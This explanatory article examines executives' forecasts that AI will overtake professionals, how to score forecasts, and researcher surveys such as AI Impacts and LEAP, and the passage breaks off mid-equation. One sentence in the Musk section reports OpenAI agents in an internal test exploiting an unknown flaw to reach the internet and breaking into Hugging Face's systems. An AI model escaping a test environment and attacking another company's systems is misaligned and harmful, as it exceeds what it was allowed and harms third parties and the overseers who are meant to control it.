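# Forecasts that AI will overtake human professionals: what they claim and how reliable they are

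## The predictions and how a forecast is judged

Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will match or overtake human professionals are nearly as old as AI research. The recent ones mostly concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code. Heads of AI companies make many of the boldest forecasts, usually in interviews or social media posts, and news outlets report them in shortened form. Three such forecasts, from 2025 and 2026, differ more than a reader of the headlines would guess.

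### Three dated predictions

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks" in an interview with the Financial Times. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples of people who work at a computer. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. TechSpot (2026) reproduced the newspaper's own post of the interview, dated 12 February 2026, so his deadline falls between February and August 2027.

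In June 2026 Suleyman told The Verge that people had misread him. He had said "tasks", and jobs are a broader category, as Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (2026) reported. He is right about the wording. Dellinger (2026), in *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, still treats the clarification as a retreat, and points out that in 2024 Suleyman had described AI models as "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Suleyman now expects that parts of office work will "increasingly become digitized, automated", but he gives no amount or date, so the forecast can't be shown to be wrong. That makes the February version the better one to keep, whichever reading of his clarification is fairer.

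On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, wrote on the social network X that AI "will be able to do anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)" and would do so "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2027. According to Raj (2026), *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*, Musk was replying to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, who had remarked that people were running out of things to say AI could not do. Rauch had been writing about AI agents, which are systems that receive a goal and work through the steps with little human help, running programs, reading the results and trying again. The agents in the news that week belonged to OpenAI. During an internal test, they had found an unknown flaw in a piece of software, used it to reach the internet, and broken into the systems of another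 company, Hugging Face, in an attack involving about 700 agents.

Musk had made a similar forecast before. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported in April 2024 that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, compares the two forecasts. He counts the first as a miss and thinks Musk has simply moved the date back two years. The date did slip, but the claim also changed, and Musk stated it with more confidence. In 2024 he spoke of AI "smarter than any one human" and hedged with "my guess" and "probably". In 2026 he restricted the claim to digital work, extended it to every digital task, and dropped the hedges. Within weeks he had changed it again. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*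 (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September he predicted AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

The oldest of the three comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in an interview that Axios ran on 28 May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him in the now-famous sentence that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei himself described a future in which cancer has a cure, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios presented as one very possible scenario among others. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay.

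Amodei's window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. His assessment counts against the one-year version of Amodei's prediction but leaves the five-year version open. As of early December 2026, none of the three predictions has reached its final deadline, and Suleyman's will be the first to reach it.

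### What a usable forecast contains

To be checkable, a forecast needs a subject, a threshold (the exact level of performance or change that the forecaster expects), a date, and a probability. The table breaks the three predictions into these parts and marks which are missing.

| Part | Suleyman, February 2026 | Musk, August 2026 | Amodei, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what | AI, on the computer work of lawyers, accountants and others. Gap: which systems, and in how many firms | AI, on anything digital. Gap: one system, or many specialised ones together | AI, on entry-level white-collar jobs. Gap: which country, and which jobs count as entry-level |
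| Threshold | Human level on most tasks, then full automation of most. Gap: which human, and "most" by number or by hours | Superhuman on everything. Gap: better than a typical worker, or than the best one alive | Half of the jobs gone; unemployment at 10–20%. Gap: half of what starting number |
| Date | February to August 2027 | End of 2027 | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Probability | None | None | None, only "could" |

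All three men gave a date, which many forecasters don't do, but none gave a probability. Their thresholds vary a good deal in quality. Amodei's unemployment figure is the best, because governments publish unemployment rates every month and the meaning of 10% is clear, although one would still have to show that AI was the cause. Musk's threshold, "anything digital", is the most demanding. Read strictly, his forecast fails if people are still better at even one digital task in January 2028. Few of his readers would hold him to that, but without an agreed rule, his admirers and critics will each choose their own.

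The predictions also concern different kinds of event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment, and both from the transformation of society. (Language models did most of the drafting, and human researchers directed and checked it.) Musk is talking about capability, so his forecast could come true even if no law firm had bought the software. Amodei is talking about the labour market, so Musk could be right and Amodei wrong. Suleyman combines capability and deployment, since "human-level performance" is a capability and "fully automated" sounds like a description of offices that have already changed.

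Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because he told Axios that he was speaking up so that government and other companies would prepare. He also proposed remedies, including a tax on AI companies' revenue. If governments listen and the job losses never come, the forecast will have failed as a prediction of what will happen, but it may have succeeded as a warning about what would happen if nobody acted. Adding a probability to the forecast would not settle which standard applies, but stating a condition would, for example "if policy stays as it is today".

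A loose prediction is easy to make checkable. Suleyman's, for example, could become a 40% probability that, by 12 August 2027, an AI product on general sale will complete more than half of the tasks on a published list of accountants' computer work without human correction. To count as complete, the work would have to be acceptable to practising accountants who do not know who did it. The 40% is arbitrary, and Suleyman might well say 90%. He might also dislike the list of tasks. But these disagreements would be clear before the date rather than after it.

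### Probability, resolution and the Brier score

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. Words are less precise. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2025 that his company would "probably" have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. One listener might take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. The word "could" is even less precise, because it fits any probability above zero.

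Resolving a forecast means settling it as right or wrong by a rule fixed in advance. Marcus offered Musk a bet of a million dollars on each of the two predictions, and by his account Musk never answered. Such a bet is useful even to people who don't care about the money, because the two sides must first agree on what would count as winning. AI forecasters often use benchmarks for the same purpose. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A forecast such as "a system will score 90% on this benchmark by December" can be resolved with very little argument, but a set of test questions covers much less than a profession does.

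Forecasters usually give the timing of an event as a median, the middle value. If five people name the years 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, and it would still be 2035 if the last person had said 3000. A single forecaster's median is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2035 therefore sees an even chance that the event comes later or never.

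Once forecasts have probabilities and have resolved, anyone can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and o = 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and the score for a series of forecasts is the average. Suppose that three people forecast rain for each of five days, and it rains on four of those days.

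- Anna says 80% every day. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each wet day and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on the dry one, an average of 0.16.
- Ben says 100% every day. He scores 0 four times and 1 once, an average of 0.20.
- Carla says 50% every day and scores 0.25 whatever the weather does.

Ben and Anna both named the likelier outcome every day, but Ben scores worse because he gave the dry day no chance at all. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so over many forecasts there is no advantage in sounding more or less sure than one is. Musk's "will", if taken literally as 100%, can only score 0 or 1, and Amodei's "could" can't be scored because it doesn't state a probability.

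Anna's record also illustrates calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. She said 80%, and it rained on 80% of the days, but five days are far too few to establish that she is well calibrated. That takes at least dozens of resolved forecasts, so a single famous prediction reveals little about the person who made it, even when it comes true. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues named the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

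### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders have an advantage that outsiders lack: they see systems before release and know what their firms plan to spend. They also have money riding on what investors, customers and regulators believe. Amodei told Axios that critics accuse AI companies of hype, and his answer was to ask the critics what follows if the companies are right. The incentive does not always push towards bolder claims, either. Dellinger describes a run of executives who talked about replacing workers until 2025 and about helping them by mid-2026, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia went from saying that nobody should have to program to warning that the world might run out of software engineers. It's hard to tell from outside how much of this is new evidence and how much is new messaging. Sarma and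 colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and the three predictions above all fail that test. (How company leaders have actually scored is a separate matter, and their record is better than this might lead one to expect.)

Surveys of AI researchers collect the views of thousands of people who know the technology, so no single person's stake dominates. But building a system is a different skill from forecasting. Sarma and colleagues report that the way a survey frames its question can move the researchers' median date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same, which suggests that their beliefs about timing are not firm.

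Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in scored tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions such as elections and wars. They are used to putting numbers on their forecasts and to getting worse Brier scores when they are overconfident. But most of them are not AI specialists, and habits that work well when the world changes slowly might mislead them about a fast-changing field. The general public has neither the technical knowledge nor the scored record, so surveys of the public are mainly useful for measuring what people expect and as a baseline that any expert ought to beat.

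Some scenario modellers project trends in computing power and investment to work out when AI would reach a given level if the trends held. Others write a detailed story of how the next few years might go. Sarma and colleagues compare these stories to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario can be useful even if its probability is only 10%, but it does harm when readers mistake it for the author's best guess, as they easily can from newspaper summaries.

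These groups disagree, and better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. An accountant or a lawyer who reads that AI will take over most of the work by next summer therefore can't settle the matter by picking the most impressive forecaster. They need to find out exactly what the forecaster claims, how accurate claims of that kind have been, and what would follow for the profession if this one came true.

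## What it means for AI to overtake a professional, and the dates given

Forecasters use "overtake", "surpass" and "human-level" for different achievements. For example, a lawyer handling the sale of a small family company drafts the contract, advises the owners on how much liability to accept after the sale, negotiates with the buyer's lawyer, and finally signs a formal opinion that the papers are in order. A forecast that AI will overtake her by 2030 could mean several different things.

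### What "overtake" can mean

A prediction that AI will overtake a lawyer might concern one task, her job or her whole profession. An AI that drafts a better contract than she does has overtaken her at a task. To overtake her at the job, it would also have to do the work that no job description lists, such as noticing that the two brothers who own a company have stopped speaking to each other. The profession also includes court advocates and tax specialists, who share little with her beyond a licence. People who already use AI also distinguish between tasks and jobs. In an Anthropic survey of roughly 9,700 users of its model Claude, 14% thought AI could handle 60–90% of their tasks, but only about 4% thought it could do their entire job, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*.

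An AI can produce the same text as a lawyer's written opinion, word for word, but the buyer wants the lawyer's signature under it because she has a licence to lose and insurance that pays if she is wrong. Some people will call signing a task that AI can't do, while others will call it a legal rule that has nothing to do with ability. On the second view, AI could overtake lawyers completely even if every opinion still carried a human signature.

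Forecasts that AI will overtake lawyers also depend on which lawyers they mean, and some set a low bar. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88–97% on most such tasks by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". For a contract, that means a usable draft, but one far below what the best lawyers write. Negotiation is harder to rank because the result depends on the other side. An AI might beat the average lawyer and lose to the best, and if both sides use the same AI, neither gains much.

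Cost matters as well. If her draft costs the client $1,000 and an AI produces an equally good one for $4,000 of computing, the AI has matched her on quality, but nobody will buy its draft. If the AI's draft cost $40, it would change her business. A forecast that mentions only quality does not distinguish between these cases.

Finally, AI might overtake her in a test or in practice. A test supplies the facts and has a marking scheme. In the actual sale, the owners forget to mention a lawsuit, and a good lawyer asks the question that brings it out. An AI could therefore give better advice than she does on the written case but still advise these clients less well.

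"AI will overtake lawyers" could refer to a task, a job or the whole profession. It could compare AI with the average lawyer or the best, on quality alone or on quality at a given cost, and in a test or in live practice. Together these choices allow 24 readings, or 48 if people also disagree about whether signing documents counts. Formal definitions are meant to reduce that number.

### Four definitions of human-level and expert-level AI

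AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, wrote two of the most widely used definitions for its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives both in full. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents should consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

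The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey series run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and attaches numbers to it. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and models of AI progress, uses "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (Its latest dates, from November 2026, depend on how far AI speeds up its own development.)

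| | HLMI | FAOL | LEAP's AGI | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | Every occupation, including physical ones | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Human to beat | "Human workers", with no level given | "Human workers", with no level given | A professional at the 90th percentile, at 2025 performance | Top experts; equalling them is enough |
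| Cost | Below a human's | Below a human's | Up to five times a human's | No limit in the short definition |
| Availability | Feasible is enough | Feasible is enough | On the market | Not part of the short definition |

For the lawyer, these would be different events. The LEAP threshold sets a high standard for quality, since the AI must outperform someone who is better than nine in ten of her colleagues. That standard is fixed at its 2025 level, so lawyers who improve by working with AI don't raise it. But the definition also lets the AI fall short on a tenth of her tasks, which could include signing, and cost five times as much as she does. A firm could therefore decide to keep its lawyers even if a system met every part of the definition.

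High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would affect a professional more than a machine that was only better at her work, because HLMI must also be cheaper. The definition of HLMI excludes tasks in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service. It doesn't make clear whether the professional's signature is one of these tasks, so the answer depends on how each respondent reads it.

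Small changes of wording can matter, because AI might beat a very good lawyer years before it beats the best one alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition with the 90th percentile in the main text, but a footnote on the same page describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

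People who say AGI has arrived and people who say it is 25 years away may disagree about little except the definition, since AGI already exists under a loose enough one. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% of those polled thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model might begin the AGI era.

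### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It contacts people who recently published at leading AI conferences and journals (two venues at first, six since 2023). The questions have stayed the same apart from small edits and additions, so the rounds can be compared. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest round, which was carried out in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) gives the main results as a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098.

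| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The first report on the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), had 2059 for HLMI; the later paper has 2060.)

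Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The 2047 date was calculated this way, so hardly anyone need have given that year as an answer.

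Researchers' expectations barely changed between 2016 and 2022. The date they expected for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) then moved 13 years closer in about 15 months, a period that included ChatGPT's release, and another five years closer by the end of 2024. From 2016 to 2024, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight years of that drop are due to time passing, and the other 19 are due to researchers expecting HLMI at an earlier date.

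The 50% dates can understate how seriously researchers take earlier ones. In the 2023 round, the pooled answers also put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. Mustafa Suleyman's and Elon Musk's deadlines fall in that same year, but their claims cover only computer work, which is an easier threshold than every task including physical ones. The researchers would presumably have given those claims somewhat more than a 10% chance, so they disagree with the executives without dismissing their dates.

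### Why jobs come 56 years after tasks

The two columns of dates can't both be right if one takes the definitions literally. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people also does every task of a lawyer, a surgeon and a truck driver. HLMI therefore brings FAOL with it, and for any year t:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The answers are the opposite in all four surveys. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results, Zvi asked whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and the world to then make little use of it for several generations. Grace and colleagues also found the gap surprising and wrote that they do not know why it exists.

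One possible explanation is that people don't think of a job as a sum of tasks. They may picture a list of activities such as drafting and research when asked about "every task", but when asked about a lawyer, they may picture a person who also decides which task comes next and takes the blame when it goes wrong. Deciding what comes next is itself a task, so HLMI should cover it, but a researcher who spends only a few seconds on the question may not notice this.

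Respondents may also be thinking about adoption, not just feasibility. Both questions include an instruction to ignore adoption, but the words "full automation of labour" suggest a world without jobs, which could naturally lead respondents to think about trade unions, licensing laws and customers who want to talk to a human being. The 56 years would then partly reflect a forecast about society, which AI Impacts tried to exclude. We can't tell from the published dates how much of the gap comes from this.

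The questions before FAOL probably affect the answers too. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they think would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just answered "80 years" for that occupation can't consistently answer "20 years" for all occupations. No such questions come before the HLMI question. The HLMI question also includes an assumption that the FAOL question lacks, that human scientific activity continues without major disruption, but fear of war or collapse would have to be very strong to add half a century to the FAOL estimate.

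The preparation may make people think about the hardest cases, in which case the FAOL dates are more carefully considered and the HLMI dates are too early. Or it may lead them to think of an exotic occupation where customers want a human, even though they were supposed to ignore that preference, in which case the FAOL dates are too late. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by asking HLMI respondents to name the hardest task first.

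The gap between HLMI and FAOL was already present in the raw 2023 answers, before any curve was fitted, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Respondents asked to name a year for a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for a probability 20 years ahead gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. However, the statistics do make the dates look firmer than they are. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that the FAOL answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the pooled date of 2116 falls between two groups and doesn't represent the view of either.

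The raw numbers also show a second effect of wording, unrelated to the distinction between tasks and jobs. AI Impacts asks half its respondents "in how many years will the chance be 50%?" and the other half "what is the chance within 20 years?" Someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both. In 2023, the first wording put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

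The gap between the dates for tasks and jobs has not been steady either. From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved one year closer while the FAOL date moved 28 years further off, and then both came closer. The answers also tend to be round numbers. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years. Most respondents seem to have a rough sense of "fairly soon" or "not in my lifetime", which they turn into a number when asked for one. The direction the dates move between surveys with the same wording is better evidence than any single date.

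Adamczewski found that news reports mention the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than those for full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts' own first report on the 2022 survey gave only the HLMI forecast and admitted that this was a biased choice. The latest results give 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, so a journalist could report either year as the forecast for human-level AI and cite the same researchers.

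Adamczewski's remedy was to pool the answers to the two questions and report a range. For the 2023 answers, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and there is no particular reason to think the middle of two conflicting answers is correct. His other suggestion, to show how much individuals disagree, is easier to accept. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

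### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP surveys a standing panel every month, so it can follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced LEAP, says the aim is to map the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters. Its public group has about 1,400 members, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as especially engaged.

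Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI, in the sense of the table above, exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The words "if it happens at all" are easy to lose in a summary. An 80% chance that AGI comes, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, make a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On these figures the probability passes 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is rough arithmetic, since medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly.)

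That is later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, although LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet on scope and cost: the AI need not do physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks and may cost five times as much as a person. The LEAP panel also gave its forecast more than a year after the AI Impacts survey, and still expected a longer wait. Part of the reason may be that LEAP's definition requires a product on the market and a majority of experts who recognise it, while HLMI only has to be feasible. The two groups also consist of different people. Whatever the reason, a definition that sounds harder does not always have a later date.

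The same panelists expect AI to be able to do single tasks much sooner. The institute asked when an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Experts therefore expect AI to handle a day's programming work about 20 years before it can handle the full range of office professions. As before, the date for tasks is earlier than the date for jobs, but here the two thresholds really are different, so the answers are consistent.

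### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

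The institute had instead asked the panelists what percentage of LEAP's panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Suppose one expert thinks progress will be ambiguous and is sure that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect a 23% vote on average, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

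Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a writer who uses the name titotal, pointed this out, and in December 2025 the institute corrected both its report and the announcement. The corrected result is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI "most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question also relies on a vote of the panel, but it avoids the problem by asking for the probability that the vote passes 50%.

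Another objection concerned the scenarios themselves. Even in the "slow progress" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Panelists who expected less than that still had to divide their votes among the three scenarios, and a label such as "slow" may influence what people consider normal. One of the report's co-authors replied that "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that more options would have made the survey longer. The co-author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply is fair as a reading of the instructions, but if people can't agree on whether a scenario describes the present, their votes on whether it will describe 2030 reflect that disagreement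 as well as their different expectations of progress.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In October 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its employees' expectations of AI with those of US adults. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed a nationally weighted sample of 10,980 adults in August, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll the same month. NDTV reports that 91% of the staff expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Another poll in September put the public figure at 44%. On average, staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers say 28%.

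Anthropic's employees and the US public differ more about what AI will be able to do than about what it can do now. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thinks today's AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten employees expect AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults say AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of employees.

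Occupation and experience with AI explain some, but not most, of the difference in what people expect for their own work. US workers in computing, engineering and science expect AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them say 40%, still far below Anthropic's 75%. Anthropic's staff work in an environment built around its own model, and they may have seen how fast internal systems improve. They also chose to join a company whose plan assumes rapid progress and whose value depends on other people believing in that plan. The survey results can't be used to separate these influences. They are good evidence that the staff believe what their chief executive says in public, which some critics of AI companies doubt, and weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

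The 75% is the share of work that AI could do, at a level each employee judged privately, and 95% of the same staff expect the company's headcount to grow within a year. LEAP's experts, as Wladawsky-Berger reports, expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Both figures are for the same year, but they aren't rival forecasts, because the 75% is about what AI will be able to do at a single AI company and the 18% is about how much the entire country will use it.

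### Who is missing, and how old the answers are

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. In *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace points out that an analysis of 199 other surveys would predict a rate of around 10% for a list of this size. She also says that, to avoid a biased sample, the team writes to every author it can find, pays those who answer, and describes the survey only as being about "the future of AI progress". These precautions are sensible, but most of the people invited still didn't take part.

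The sampling gap that matters most for the dates is at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented, because the companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. Including more of those researchers would probably have made the dates earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. Anthropic's staff survey also supports this.

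Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate in 2023. They expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who studied in North America, so their lower response rate would tend to make the survey's dates later. Women responded at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of those invited. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. Grace thinks people who work on AI safety are more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

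LEAP has a different weakness, which is that the institute selects its experts, and a monthly survey presumably suits people who have time for one. Its public group is also more engaged than the public at large. The Cybernews poll is too small to be strong evidence, and Anthropic's internal poll covers a single employer. None of these samples has a separate group for practising lawyers or accountants. They are included among the US workers in the Morning Consult survey, who judge their own work but don't necessarily know much about AI. The AI researchers know the technology, but few have experience of professional work such as negotiating the sale of a company.

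By December 2026, the AI Impacts answers are two years old, the LEAP answers about seven months old and the Anthropic answers four months old, which is a long time in this field. In both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panel how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' answers changed by a point or less. Nobody has repeated the HLMI and FAOL questions with the same kind of sample since December 2024. Given the direction of the last two rounds, a new one would probably produce earlier dates, but we can only guess how much earlier.

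## The argument from converging technologies

Survey dates such as 2042 come without reasons, but futurists who expect AI to overtake experts soon often give one. AI is advancing alongside robotics, biotechnology and chipmaking, and they argue that each field speeds up the others. Such fields are usually called converging technologies. Convergence requires more than simultaneous progress, because fields can all improve without helping one another.

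### Where the idea comes from

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, often abbreviated to NBIC. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, who both worked at the foundation, published the resulting report in 2002 as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*.

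Advocates of convergence argued that the fields meet at the same physical scale. Bainbridge and Roco (2006) point out in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* that a DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres wide and that the smallest transistors of the time were about 50. A tool for seeing or building things at that size is useful to both biologists and chipmakers. The advocates expected convergence to change science far more than earlier mergers of fields, such as biochemistry, had.

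In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off, and a new method then takes over. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing since the US census of 1890. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

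Ray Kurzweil expected many "intertwined technological revolutions" to produce the singularity, by which he meant change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his predictions that an AI will do everything a human can by 2029 and that people will have merged with machine intelligence by 2045.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. This assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and it counts each decade at its final rate: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, since both numbers are enormous. The bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress in a way that can be measured, as computing power per dollar can.

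### The three premises

As an argument about professional work, convergence needs three premises:

1. Each of the fields improves exponentially.
2. Gains in one field speed up the others.
3. The combined effect reaches the level of human experts soon.

Computing provides by far the best evidence for the first premise. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the human brain's raw computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. The fastest machine passed that figure around 2013, a good result for this kind of forecast. His price forecast was less accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power by about 2023, but that year's best graphics cards cost more and delivered roughly a tenth of it at most.

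Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model. Let W be what engineers know about building computers and V the computing power a dollar buys. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing available, dW/dt = bV. Together these give

dW/dt = abW

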